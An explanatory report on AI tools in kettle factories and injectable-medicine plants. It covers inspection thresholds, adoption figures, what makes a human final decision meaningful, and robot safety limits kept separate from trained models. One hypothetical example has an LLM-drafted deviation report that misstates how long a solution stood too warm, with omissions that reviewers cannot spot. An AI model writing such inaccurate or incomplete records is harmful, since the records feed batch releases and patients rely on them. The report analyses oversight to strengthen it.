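# AI tools in factories and pharmaceutical plants: how they change work and what a human final decision guarantees

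## How factories and medicine plants work and where AI enters

Manufacturers use artificial intelligence (AI) to guide robot arms, inspect products, answer workers' questions, operate machines from spoken commands and draft quality documents. Firms that install these tools and their regulators commonly say that a person keeps the final decision. This decision settles what happens to a product, machine or document, such as whether to accept a part or release a batch of medicine. How much protection this provides depends on details of plant work that outsiders rarely see, starting with who decides what in a plant without AI.

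### From steel coil to boxed kettle

An electric kettle starts as a coil of stainless steel. When the coil reaches the factory, a receiving inspector compares the supplier's certificate with the order, measures a sample, and accepts the coil or sends it back. A press then cuts and bends the steel into kettle bodies. A machine controller runs the press. It is a small, rugged computer that reads sensors and switches motors, valves and heaters many times a second. The operator, the worker in charge of the press during a shift, loads the coil, starts the cycle, clears jams and occasionally takes out a body to measure it. If the measurements drift, the operator adjusts a setting within limits set by a process engineer, or stops the press and calls a maintenance technician. The technician finds the fault, replaces the worn part and hands the press back to the operator.

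Further along, a robot welds the heating plate to the body, assembly workers fit the handle, switch and lid, and an inspector or a camera looks for dents and scratches. Each kettle then goes through an electrical safety test and a leak test. The test equipment compares each reading with a limit, and kettles within the limits move on to packing without anyone making a decision about them. In effect, an engineer made the final decision on these kettles months earlier by choosing the limits. If a kettle fails, an operator sets it aside, and if a lot is doubtful, a quality engineer decides whether to scrap, repair or ship it.

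### From raw material to released vial

A medicine plant also has operators, technicians and controllers, and its filling lines break down much as presses do, but it releases products on a different basis. For example, a firm that sells hospitals an injectable local anaesthetic in glass vials can test only a sample for sterility, because opening a vial to test it uses it up. For the remaining vials, the firm relies on proof that it made the whole batch properly. Good manufacturing practice (GMP), the binding quality rules for making medicines, requires the firm to keep that proof in writing.

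The active ingredient, vials and rubber stoppers go into quarantine when they arrive. Laboratory analysts test samples, and the quality unit clears the materials for use or rejects them. (The quality unit is the part of a US-regulated drug firm that must approve or reject procedures, specifications and batches.) An operator weighs out the ingredient, a colleague checks the weight, and both sign. They dissolve the ingredient in highly purified water, pass the solution through a filter fine enough to hold back bacteria, and fill the vials on an enclosed line. Inspectors or an inspection machine then examine every filled vial for cracks, poor seals and floating particles. Throughout, the quantities, times, readings and signatures for that batch are added to a file called the batch record. Before any of this begins, the firm must have validated its processes and systems, which means producing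 documented evidence that they reliably do what they are meant to do. This requirement covers software that affects quality as well as equipment such as sterilisers.

If the solution stands at 27 °C for forty minutes when the approved limit is 25 °C, that is a deviation, a recorded departure from an approved procedure or limit. The operator reports it. A quality specialist investigates what caused it, whether it harmed the batch and what should change, and adds a report to the batch record. Once the laboratory results are in, quality staff review the record, including any deviations, and the quality unit approves or rejects the batch. In the European Union, a named individual called a Qualified Person must certify each medicine batch before release.

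Unlike a kettle, which usually leaves the factory unless something stops it, a medicine stays in the warehouse until somebody signs its release. That person has rarely looked at the vials and relies on a file, so their judgement can be no better than the information that other people, and increasingly software, have put into it.

### Fixed programs, trained models and what comes out of them

The controller on the kettle press follows fixed rules written by engineers, such as switching off a heater at a certain temperature. Another engineer can read these rules and predict what the machine will do. A trained model gets its behaviour from examples instead. To build one that finds dents, developers collect thousands of photographs that people have labelled as good or dented, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers closely match the labels. The resulting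 model contains no written definition of a dent, so developers estimate its reliability by testing it on photographs that were not used in training. This estimate holds only while new items resemble the old ones, and it may no longer hold if, for example, a new supplier's steel has a shinier finish.

Much automation contains no trained model. A welding robot that repeats the same programmed path does not need one, and neither does a leak tester.

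Trained models in factories and medicine plants can be grouped by their output. In robotics, the output is movement. For example, a model uses a camera image of a bin of loose handles to compute where a gripper should close, and a controller moves the arm there. Some of these arms are collaborative robots, or cobots, designed to share a workspace with people without a full safety fence. Because the arm acts on the model's output immediately, a worker can stop it but can hardly approve each grasp beforehand.

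An inspection model typically outputs a score for how likely it is that an item has a defect, such as a dent in a kettle body or a speck of glass in a vial. The score has an effect only when a person or a program acts on it. A program might, for example, open a gate that drops the vial into a reject bin.

Assistants produce text or commands using a large language model (LLM), an AI model that produces text. With added tools, they can search records or operate software and machines. A technician might ask an assistant what a fault code on the press means, an operator might tell it to slow the line, and a quality specialist might have it draft the deviation report on the solution that stood too warm. A wrong command can disturb a machine within seconds, while a wrong sentence in a deviation report does harm more slowly, because it becomes part of the evidence somebody later uses to release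 the batch. Each of these arrangements may include a reviewer, the worker who accepts or rejects an AI output, whatever their job title.

### Counting an inspection model's errors

The AI or the reviewer can make two kinds of error in an inspection. A missed defect is a faulty item passed as good, and a false alarm is a good item flagged as faulty. The balance between the two depends on the confidence threshold, which is the score at which the plant acts on an AI output, flags it or sends it to a person. The invented figures below are for 1,000 kettle bodies, 20 of them dented. The model scores each body from 0 (almost certainly good) to 1 (almost certainly dented).

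| Setting | Good bodies passed | False alarms | Dented bodies caught | Missed defects | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag at 0.5 or above | 931 | 49 | 18 | 2 | 92.5% |
| Flag at 0.2 or above | 882 | 98 | 19 | 1 | 92.5% |
| Flag nothing | 980 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 50% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of good items passed and the share of faulty items caught. With the threshold at 0.5, the model passes 931 of 980 good bodies (95%) and catches 18 of 20 dented ones (90%), which averages to 92.5%. Ordinary accuracy, the share of all items that the model classifies correctly, can mislead when faults are rare. A system that flags nothing classifies 98% of these bodies correctly, against 94.9% for the model at 0.5, but catches no dented ones. Its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as tossing a coin for each item.

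Balanced accuracy also has a limitation. It is the same at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.2, even though the lower threshold halves the missed defects and doubles the false alarms. Whether that is a good trade depends on how serious each error is, so the right threshold for dents in kettles may not be right for specks of glass in injections. The threshold also affects the reviewer's workload. If a worker rechecks only what the model flags, a threshold of 0.5 means rechecking 67 kettle bodies, 49 of them good, while a threshold of 0.2 means rechecking 117, 98 of them good. The worker never sees the dented bodies that the model passes, so careful rechecking cannot catch them.

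### How common robots and AI are

Counts of robots are more reliable than counts of AI. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's association, counts industrial robots, broadly meaning reprogrammable arms and similar machines, whether or not a trained model guides them. Factories worldwide had a record 5 million in operation in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier, and installed over 600,000 new ones that year, according to the IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). China installed 354,000 of these, or 59%, followed by the United States with almost 38,500 and Japan with 36,219. Popa's *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'* (2026) reported that installations in the European Union fell by 11%. The IFR forecast 655,000 installations worldwide for 2026.

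Factory robots are concentrated in a few industries. In China, electrical and electronics firms installed 96,400 in 2025, the car industry 78,900, and metal and machinery firms 78,700, together about 72% of the national total, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). Robot use also varies between countries. The IFR (2026) put the world average at 152 robots per 10,000 employees and Germany's figure at 469. Machines that carry goods around may be counted separately, as professional service robots. Suppliers shipped almost 250,000 of those in 2025, including 117,000 for transport and logistics.

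Statisticians mostly ask firms whether they use AI at all, so a firm where one office worker uses a chatbot can count the same as one with a fully automated inspection line. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) analysed a US Census Bureau survey with about 117,000 responding businesses, a response rate of around 10%. They found that about 18% of firms used AI and that manufacturing lagged behind sectors such as information and finance. Among the users, 52% applied AI to sales and marketing, while production was one of the functions where they were least likely to use it. Weighting by employment, which gives large firms more influence, raises the share of firms using AI to 32% in the working-paper version, for the period from November 2025 to January 2026.

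These numbers go out of date quickly. By early October 2026, the share of all US businesses using AI had reached 24.6%, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a page by the consultancy Kent Applied that draws on the same survey. Among firms with 250 or more employees, the share was 40.7%, according to a chart in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026).

In *AI Adoption in US Manufacturing Has Quadrupled Since 2023*, Kronenberg (2026) calculated from the Census data that 13.9% of US manufacturers used AI in February 2026, though the article, published by a seller of factory software, also gives 12.6%. Either figure is a fair rough guide to the level of adoption, but the growth claimed in the title is much less reliable. In November 2025 the Census Bureau widened its question from AI used in producing goods or services to AI used in any business function,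 and Willison marks the figures before and after that change as not comparable.

European data have a similar weakness. Eurostat's *Digitalisation in Europe* (2026) reports that 20% of EU businesses used AI in 2025. Inzonex's *State of AI Adoption in European Manufacturing 2026* (2026), a secondary compilation of Eurostat figures, gives 17.3% for manufacturers with ten or more employees. It dates that figure to 2024, when the average for all sectors was 13.5%, but the shares it lists alongside for construction and transport fit the 2025 figures in data.europa.eu's *Artificial intelligence in Europe*. The manufacturing figure therefore seems more likely to be from 2025, which would put European manufacturers below the average, not above it.

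The manufacturers that had AI most often used it for marketing and sales (30.4%) and business administration or management (27.1%). The OECD described AI adoption in manufacturing as "modest and highly fragmented" in a chapter that draws on interviews with European firms and business associations between December 2024 and April 2025. That description may already be out of date. In Finland, the share of enterprises using AI across all sectors rose by 17 percentage points in a year to 55% in spring 2026, according to Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026).

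None of these counts lists medicine plants separately. The US industrial classification includes them in chemical manufacturing, and the Chinese robot figures list only the three largest customer industries. A drug firm would also answer yes to the Census question if it used AI only to search for new molecules or write advertisements, and not in production.

The closest available figure on who makes decisions comes from a Eurobarometer poll of small, medium-sized and mid-cap EU companies. It covered AI together with "algorithmic management", meaning digital systems that help managers with tasks, schedules, performance and staffing. According to The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026), 42% of the companies used such tools, most of the users described that use as limited and experimental, and only 2% fully automated decisions. Most said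 that people still make the decisions. These answers are self-reported, mainly concern office and staffing decisions, and don't show how much a person checks before deciding. A plant manager could truthfully say that a person decides both when a Qualified Person works through an entire batch record and when a worker sees only the kettles that a camera has flagged.

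## What counts as a human final decision

Firms describe several different arrangements as leaving the decision to a human, and a simple way to tell them apart is to ask what happens when the person does nothing. If a Qualified Person does nothing, the batch is held, but most kettles leave the factory even if the worker who rechecks flagged ones does nothing.

### Five arrangements

Under an advice arrangement, a person considers the AI output along with other information. For example, software flags a bearing on the kettle press as likely to fail within a week. A maintenance technician inspects the bearing, looks at the production plan and picks a day to replace it. Under an approval arrangement, the AI proposes a specific result and the system holds it until a person accepts it. An LLM's draft of a deviation report is an example if it enters the batch record only after a quality specialist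 signs it.

Under a flagging arrangement, software settles the easy cases and sends the rest to a person. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) describe a technique called conformal prediction that can do this for sorting tasks. The model gives a set of labels that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability, say 95%. If the set has a single label, the software acts on it, and if it has several, a person picks one. On certain tasks, restricting people to the set made the joint decisions more accurate. However, a cracked vial that gets only the label "good" never reaches the person.

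Under supervision, the machine acts while a person watches and may step in, as when an operator stands beside a robot picking handles out of a bin. Under preset limits, an engineer decides beforehand what the machine may do, and nobody needs to be present when it acts. The leak tester on the kettle line works this way without any AI.

### Loops, command and levels of automation

Policy documents mostly describe human oversight in terms of loops. The European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019) defines human-in-the-loop as human intervention in every decision cycle of a system, which it considers "neither possible nor desirable" in many cases. Human-on-the-loop means that people can intervene while designing the system and monitor it in operation. Human-in-command is broader and includes the power to decide when, or whether, to use the system. A plant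 manager who can take an inspection camera off the line is in command of it even if nobody reviews its results, so human-in-command can be combined with any of the five arrangements.

Other writers use the same words differently. In *Ethical AI*, an article for factory automation specialists, Bisoi (2025) illustrates human-in-command with a worker who reviews a machine's grading of raw materials and always makes the final decision on their use. By the Commission's definitions, that is closer to human-in-the-loop. A draft EU annex on AI in medicines manufacturing, available from the inspectorates' cooperation body PIC/S, applies human-in-the-loop to any model that informs an operator's decision. The wording may change. In February 2026, the European Medicines Agency (EMA, 2026) said the annex had drawn about 1,300 comments and was under revision, with a final version expected by the end of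 the year.

A narrower definition is more useful for judging how much protection a person provides. Under this definition, an arrangement is human-in-the-loop if an AI output takes effect only after a person has reviewed it. Advice and approval meet this definition. Flagging meets it only for the flagged items, and supervision and preset limits do not meet it.

Engineers have an older and finer scale with ten levels, which Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) developed from earlier work by Sheridan and Verplank. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 2 it lists the options, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it recommends one. At level 5 it carries out its recommendation if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts. At level 7 it acts and then always informs the person, at level 8 it informs the person only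 on request, and at level 9 it does so only if its program calls for it. At level 10 it acts and ignores the person.

| Arrangement | If the person does nothing | Approximate level |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | The AI output has no effect | 2 to 4 |
| Approval | The AI output waits | 5 |
| Flagging | Flagged items wait and the rest proceed | 5 for flagged items, 7 or above for the rest |
| Supervision | The machine carries on | 6 or 7 |
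| Preset limits | The machine carries on within the limits | 7 or above |

The difference between levels 5 and 6 is easy to overlook on a factory screen. If a program accepts its own proposal after ten seconds without an answer, the operator is supervising rather than approving, even though the "accept" and "reject" buttons look the same. The International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE) draws a similar line in its five-stage scale for medicine plants. At stage 2 the software runs a process but an operator must actively approve it, while at stage 3 the process runs automatically and the operator can revise it. At stage 1, according to CHEManager, the software runs in parallel with the regulated process and may display recommendations, but it has no direct influence on decisions that can affect quality or patient safety.

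Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens also separated four functions, each of which can be automated to a different level: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A vial inspection machine might photograph every vial and score the images, leave an operator to accept or reject the vial, and then open the reject gate itself. The operator chooses the action, but may know nothing about the vial beyond the machine's images and scores. Critics object that a single scale from manual to automatic wrongly implies that more automation always leaves people with less control. A camera that enlarges a hairline crack, for instance, automates part of the inspection and helps the inspector decide.

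### When an approval is a decision in substance

The level of automation describes who acts last, but a person can act last without deciding much. An approval is a real decision if the reviewer would have had a realistic chance of noticing a good reason to refuse, such as a dented kettle or an incorrect report, and acting on it. This requires independent information, the competence to judge it, enough time, and actual power to refuse. The refusal rate is a poor measure of whether these conditions are met, because a reviewer who agrees with an accurate model 99% of the time may be right to do so.

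Without independent information, the reviewer can check only whether the AI output looks plausible. Suppose an LLM's draft report says that the anaesthetic solution stood at 27 °C for fourteen minutes when it actually stood for forty. Only the temperature log shows the error. Confidence scores and explanations from the tool help, but they come from the same system as the proposal and can share its mistakes. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that coherent explanations can make a flawed model look legitimate. The Dutch data protection authority asks human assessors to consider all relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. Both authorities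 are concerned with decisions about people, but the reasoning also applies to products. Sterz and colleagues suggest showing the AI output only after the reviewer has formed a view, since a score seen first draws attention to evidence that agrees with it.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge raised a harder objection in 1983, about competence. Firms automate a task because the machine does it better than the operator, and then ask the same operator to check the machine. One answer is that checking a result can be easier than producing it. A technician who could never have found a worn bearing in hours of vibration data may still recognise the wear after removing the cover. Sterz and colleagues likewise ask that the reviewer know only enough to reduce the risk. Where no such check exists, though, Bainbridge's objection stands, and the reviewer's signature adds little to the machine's output.

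Good results do not prove that a reviewer is competent. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, show why with a model of tests in which candidates may use an AI assistant. Candidates who cannot do the human part of a task can forward the AI's answer, so their success rate never drops below the AI's own, which the researchers call the AI floor. If *c* is the floor and *F* is the chance that the person does the human part properly, the chance of success is

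*P* = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *F*.

If the floor is 90%, someone who contributes nothing succeeds 90% of the time, and someone who does the human part properly half the time succeeds 95%. The floor also multiplies how much a task reveals about the person by 1 − *c*/*P*, which is about 0.05 in the second case. A plant could therefore have excellent records and hardly know whether its reviewers understand them. Peh and colleagues measure people's own understanding with the AI switched off. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) includes periodic tests of operators without the system's support.

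The time an inspector needs depends on the judgement. Experienced inspectors can recognise a dent in a second or two, so a minimum of one minute per kettle, for example, would be unreasonable. The EDPS notes that checking whether a picture shows a person driving is quicker than judging whether it shows a traffic offence. The schedule also has to leave time for doubtful items, which may take fifty times as long as ordinary ones. Time is useful only while the inspector is paying attention, so the EDPS checklist includes a maximum workload per shift and no other tasks during oversight.

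A reviewer may have little power to refuse even when a procedure names them as the decision-maker, though firms may cite that procedure in response to doubts. The EDPS gives the example of Polish job centres, which used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort unemployed people into three categories of support. Advisers had formal authority to change the category, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes. Sterz and colleagues call options that make no relevant difference "pseudo-options". A "reject" button would be one if the next shift shipped the rejected kettles without checking them.

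These conditions overlap with the four that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight. The person must be able to affect the outcome, know enough about the situation, control their own actions (including their attention), and have intentions that fit the role. They argue that the first three make a person morally responsible and that effective oversight also requires fitting intentions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that work that motivates people can make such intentions more likely. Intentions matter less to whether someone decided at all. An inspector who knowingly passes dented kettles to earn a bonus has still made a decision.

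### Decisions made upstream

Even an ideal reviewer can decide only on the items that reach the workstation. In the invented kettle example, two dented bodies score below 0.5 and leave without a recheck, so whoever chose that threshold decided their fate. The threshold also affects how closely the worker can inspect each body. With ten minutes for the lot, the worker has about nine seconds for each of the 67 bodies flagged at 0.5, but only about five for each of the 117 flagged at 0.2. An engineer who lowers the threshold to catch more dents may therefore leave the worker too little time for a useful recheck.

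The people who prepare the training data decide other outcomes. If they label shallow dents near the base as good, the model will tend to pass such dents without a recheck. Even earlier, the project team chooses what to measure. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) describes how authority often begins before any final decision, when an AI system turns need into a predicted cost or merit into a score. The paper is about careers, services and other life chances, but something similar happens when a factory treats a camera's score for surface marks as the measure of a kettle's quality, even though a loose handle does not affect that score.

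Selecting cases for review can also improve oversight, according to Sterz and colleagues, because reviewers who see fewer cases can learn more about each one. Upstream decisions can also satisfy the four conditions better than decisions on the line. An engineer choosing limits for a leak test may have months of measurements, specialist training, weeks to think and the authority to delay the launch. The draft PIC/S annex recognises one such role. It makes a process expert responsible for the description of the model's intended use, which the firm must approve before acceptance testing. However, the engineer and the expert decide about a class of products under expected conditions, so they cannot account for unexpected damage to a single unit, such as a kettle hit by a forklift months later.

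Moving human judgement to an earlier stage helps only if the people there can change something, and they too can lack that authority. According to the EDPS, when England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, its external advisory group had no power to alter how Ofqual applied it.

### Four hard cases

An operator who approves 500 items an hour has 7.2 seconds for each. That can be enough to find a dent in a kettle body if the operator handles it, but it is far too little to check a deviation report against its sources. Even with kettles, a doubtful body that takes two minutes puts the operator about 17 bodies behind, so the operator needs somewhere to set it aside. The operator must also stay alert for rare faults. If the model in the example has already passed the bodies, only about one in 500 has a dent, or one an hour, and a better model would make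 dents rarer still. By the end of a shift, the operator may be approving bodies out of habit rather than deciding on each one.

A manager who signs an LLM-written summary without opening the underlying records has usually not met the condition of independent information. Omissions are the main danger, because a wrong temperature might look odd, but nothing in the summary would alert the manager to a missing deviation. Managers have always signed colleagues' summaries without rereading everything, but those colleagues had read the records and could answer questions about them, so the manager was relying on another person's judgement. The manager's signature has the same support if a quality specialist has compared the LLM's summary with the records. Without such a comparison, no human has judged whether the summary is true.

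The robot with only an emergency button is a case of supervision, and the operator's decision is real but narrow. Sterz and colleagues count reflexively hitting the button just before a robot injures a worker as a genuine decision, though they acknowledge that others might call it an instinctive jolt. In either case, the operator decides whether the robot continues. The operator cannot use the button to choose a different handle or a gentler grip. Those choices remain with the model and the people who set its limits, so it would be an overstatement to say that the operator makes the final decision on the robot's movements.

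Sources differ most on reviewers who may refuse but are penalised for delay. Sterz and colleagues distinguish pseudo-options from real options that are merely unattractive, which suggests that these reviewers still have the power to refuse. They would attribute the problem to something else, such as a conflict between the reviewer's roles. The EDPS sets a stricter standard, under which operators can exercise their authority only if they do not fear consequences for overriding the system. Its checklist includes a formal right to stop the line without risk of reprisal.

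The stricter standard seems better for a plant, provided that "consequences" does not include having to give reasons. A firm can reasonably ask why a batch is late. But if the reviewer loses a bonus for every late batch, even when the delay is justified, the firm is paying for approvals. Paperwork can have a similar but milder effect. Sterz and colleagues point out that people who must file a report after each override may let a doubtful output stand. Asking for a short reason for some approvals too would make the effort of approving and overriding more equal.

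### The value of formal authority

Defenders of formal authority can accept most of this and still want to keep it. Sterz and colleagues note that people have caught errors by automated systems, and people may be better at judging unusual cases. Requiring approval also makes delay the default when the reviewer is ill or unsure, and delaying an injectable medicine is usually safer than releasing it. When the reviewer is named, a colleague who notices something odd knows whom to tell. Giving a reviewer more time and better records also achieves little if the reviewer cannot refuse approval.

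Critics reply that the last person in the chain gets attention that should go elsewhere. The EDPS argues that firms may put off testing and repairing a system because they expect people to catch its errors, even though these are often subtle. It recommends that organisations treat a system as if it were acting on its own when operators rely heavily on its recommendations. Ji argues that research on oversight concentrates on the professional who uses the AI and neglects the people affected. In a pharmaceutical plant, those people would be the patients, who benefit from a reviewer's authority only if it changes which vials leave the warehouse.

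How much a human check protects depends on whether it adds to other protections or replaces some of them. The European Commission's 2019 guidance calls for more extensive testing where there is less human oversight, other things being equal. The draft annex on medicines covers the reverse case, in which a model has had less testing because an operator makes the decision. Suppose a well-tested camera misses two of 20 dented kettles, and a reviewer who looks at everything the camera passes finds half of the misses. One dented kettle gets through. If the firm tests less because it has a reviewer, and installs a camera that misses six, the same reviewer lets three through, one more than the well-tested camera would have missed with no reviewer.

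## Robots and the limits of human control over their movements

A worker can hardly approve each grasp of a robot arm, so people control robots by choosing their tasks, setting limits, and starting and stopping them. If somebody steps into a robot's path, sensors and fixed limits must provide most of the protection because they react faster than a person watching.

### How robots get their instructions

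The robot that welds heating plates to kettle bodies works behind a fence that keeps people out, and opening the gate stops the robot. A programmer moves the arm through a series of points and stores them, along with the speed and the moment to switch on the welding current. The controller repeats this sequence for every kettle. If a plate is 5 mm out of place, the weld will be 5 mm off too.

A cobot often runs on the same kind of stored program, without any trained model. *Advanced robotic automation* (Heinold, Rosen and Wischniewski, 2023) reviewed 11 workplace cases and classed the software in five of them as complex but not AI-based. These five included a Slovenian cobot that lifts parts and a Portuguese one that sews bags. Some cobots also offer hand-guided control, in which a worker leads the arm and so directs every movement.

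Mobile robots carry goods between workstations. *Multi-Axis Robots for Assembly Automation and Autonomous Guided Vehicles in Manufacturing*, a case study by the EU's workplace safety agency (EU-OSHA), covers a German plant that makes switches and circuit breakers. The plant's staff program the routes of its vehicles, which use sensors to measure the distance to obstacles. More flexible mobile robots receive only a destination and compute their own route on a map.

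A humanoid robot has arms and usually legs. When it walks, each step has to suit the floor and the load, so a stored path can't keep it upright. A control policy, often a trained model, turns sensor readings into joint movements many times a second. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a small humanoid that carried cubes between two points on a conveyor at Siemens. Operators could start and stop the task, a factory controller set the order of its stages, and the robot's own policy controlled its walking.

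With a trained vision model, a robot computes an object's position from a camera image instead of using a stored one. At the German plant, such a robot locates each roll of components in a transport box, computes how to lift it and places it on the next surface. A trained motion model outputs the movement itself. Engineers cannot check these movements in advance as they can a stored path, so they test a sample of situations and set limits for the rest.

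### Decisions before and after installation

Workers at the German plant have the most influence before a robot enters production. Any worker may suggest a robot. A specially trained colleague judges whether the idea is feasible, and a project team then designs the system and assesses its risks. The future operators attend the safety check and can veto the system. Once it is running, they can adjust a few settings at most. They have to use it except in some assembly steps for small batches.

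The plant's sorting robot can also work overnight or while the worker is on a break. Like every system there, it has an emergency stop button, but the button is of little use when nobody is nearby to press it. During those hours, the robot works within preset limits and without human supervision.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which sets safety requirements for machines sold in the EU, generally requires a person to start a machine deliberately. But in automatic mode, a machine such as a robot may start or restart without human intervention if this creates no hazard.

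### Stopping, slowing and limiting force

When a person presses the emergency stop button, a safety controller stops the robot, in many installations by cutting power to the motors. Releasing the button must not restart the robot. Under the Machinery Regulation, emergency stops must back up other protective measures, not replace them. Human reaction time is a good reason for this rule. If a worker takes one second to notice the danger and hit the button, an arm moving at 1 m/s travels a metre before it starts to brake.

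In a safety-rated monitored stop, the robot stops when a sensor detects a person entering its area. The motors keep their power while the safety controller checks that the robot stays still, and work can resume once the person has left. This suits a worker who occasionally enters to load parts, but on a busy factory floor every passer-by interrupts production.

Speed and separation monitoring avoids many of these interruptions by slowing the robot first. *Vision and RTLS Safety Implementation in an Experimental Human—Robot Collaboration Scenario* points out that a slower robot can also stop sooner. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) deals with robot cells in which a laser scanner monitors a protective field and a wider warning field around it. The robot runs at full speed while both fields are empty, slows steadily as a person crosses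 the warning field, and stops if the person enters the protective field.

The protective field has to be large enough for the robot to stop before the person reaches it. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for cobots from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), gives this formula for the protective distance:

S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

In 2025, ISO moved most of the specification's requirements into ISO 10218-2, its main standard for robot installations, according to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026).

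In the example below, a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s while the robot moves towards the person at 1 m/s. The system takes 0.1 seconds to react and the robot takes 0.3 seconds to stop. The robot's speed and these two times are assumptions taken from a smaller example in *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026).

| Term | Meaning | Calculation | Distance |
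|---|---|---|---|
| S_h | Distance the person covers until the robot has stopped | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 m |
| S_r | Distance the robot covers before it starts to brake | 1 × 0.1 | 0.10 m |
| S_s | Distance the robot covers while braking | ½ × 1 × 0.3 | 0.15 m |
| C | Distance a body part can reach into the field before the sensor detects it | Assumed | 0.08 m |
| Z_d | Uncertainty in the person's measured position | Assumed | 0.02 m |
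| Z_r | Uncertainty in the robot's position | Assumed | 0.02 m |
| S | Protective distance | Sum | 1.01 m |

The ½ in the braking distance assumes that the robot slows evenly, so its average speed while braking is half its starting speed. The person's walking accounts for almost two thirds of the total. If the robot moves at half the speed and stops in half the time, the protective distance falls to 0.61 m, and the person can work closer to it. The assumed margins depend heavily on the equipment. A robot's position error may be only 0.1 mm, according to *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance*, but a scanner that detects people's legs requires a much larger C because a person can lean over its beam.

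Power and force limiting allows contact, provided that it is gentle enough. The limit depends on which part of the body the robot might hit and whether it could trap that part or only bump it. For a bump, engineers treat the body part as a spring with stiffness *k*. A spring compressed with the maximum permitted force *F* stores the energy *F*²/2*k*, so the energy of the collision must not exceed that amount. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) describes how this turns into a speed limit, which in its usual form is

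*v* = *F* / √(*μk*), where 1/*μ* = 1/*m*_r + 1/*m*_h.

Here *m*_r and *m*_h are the effective masses of the robot and the body part, meaning the mass of each that takes part in the collision. With invented values of 150 N for the force, 45,000 N/m for the stiffness, 3 kg for the robot and 0.6 kg for the body part, the speed limit is 1 m/s. If the body part were four times as stiff, the limit would be 0.5 m/s.

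Force limits alone do not make a cobot safe, since even a weak arm can cut someone if it is holding a sharp-edged sheet of steel. For this reason, the 2025 standard no longer uses the term "collaborative robot". Hartmann and colleagues explain that the standard treats collaboration as a property of the whole application, including the workpiece and the task program. The firm that installs the robot has to assess these together. However, according to the machine safety firm IBF Solutions, Part 1 of the standard relaxes some control requirements for very weak robots that pose no significant hazard.

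### Why the safety functions stay separate from the AI model

A safety function must work even when other parts of the system fail, and engineers must be able to show that it will. Ding and colleagues cite a Siemens emergency stop with a button, a safety controller and two switches that cut the power. Engineers used the known failure rates of these parts to calculate a rate of 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour, or about one in 136 million hours. They cannot calculate the rate for a trained vision model from part failure rates alone, because its errors also depend on what the camera sees. To demonstrate the same rate by testing alone, a firm would need well over 15,000 robot-years of operation without a dangerous failure.

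Timing has to be predictable too. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* explains that safety standards require validated worst-case times for software and sensors. In the example above, a vision model that occasionally took an extra 0.2 seconds would raise the protective distance from 1.01 to 1.53 m, and the plant would have to allow for the longer distance all the time.

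The usual solution is to let the model propose movements while a separate safety controller checks the robot's speed, position or distance from people against fixed limits. The controller stops the robot if it violates a limit, regardless of why the model generated the movement. Ding and colleagues followed the same principle in their humanoid cell. The robot had its own obstacle detection, but they left it out of the safety argument and relied on a light curtain, a row of beams across the open side that stops the robot when something interrupts it.

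This separation can reduce efficiency. Technology experts at the German plant told EU-OSHA that the limits in ISO/TS 15066 were too conservative and could make a cobot too slow to be worth buying. They wanted more room for individual risk assessments. A simple scanner also slows the robot for a vehicle delivering parts. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring* addresses this problem by distinguishing people from machines. These efficiency concerns are fair, but a system that relaxes its limits for vehicles must be extremely unlikely to mistake a person for one. This again raises the problem of proving how often a trained model fails.

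### Learning systems under the EU Machinery Regulation

The EU allows trained models in safety functions. Its Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) will replace a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. Manufacturers will then need an outside body to assess any safety component or built-in system that has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" and performs a safety function.

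The risk assessment must also cover hazards that the manufacturer can foresee arising as the machine's behaviour evolves. A self-evolving control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules, even during a learning phase, if the change could create a hazard. Software-based safety systems must allow data on their safety decisions to be recorded, and the data must remain available for a year. People must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. Where relevant, the machine must communicate its planned actions to operators in a way they can understand.

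None of these rules requires a person to approve individual movements. The power to correct the machine is closer to what the European Commission calls human-in-command, since it concerns the whole system.

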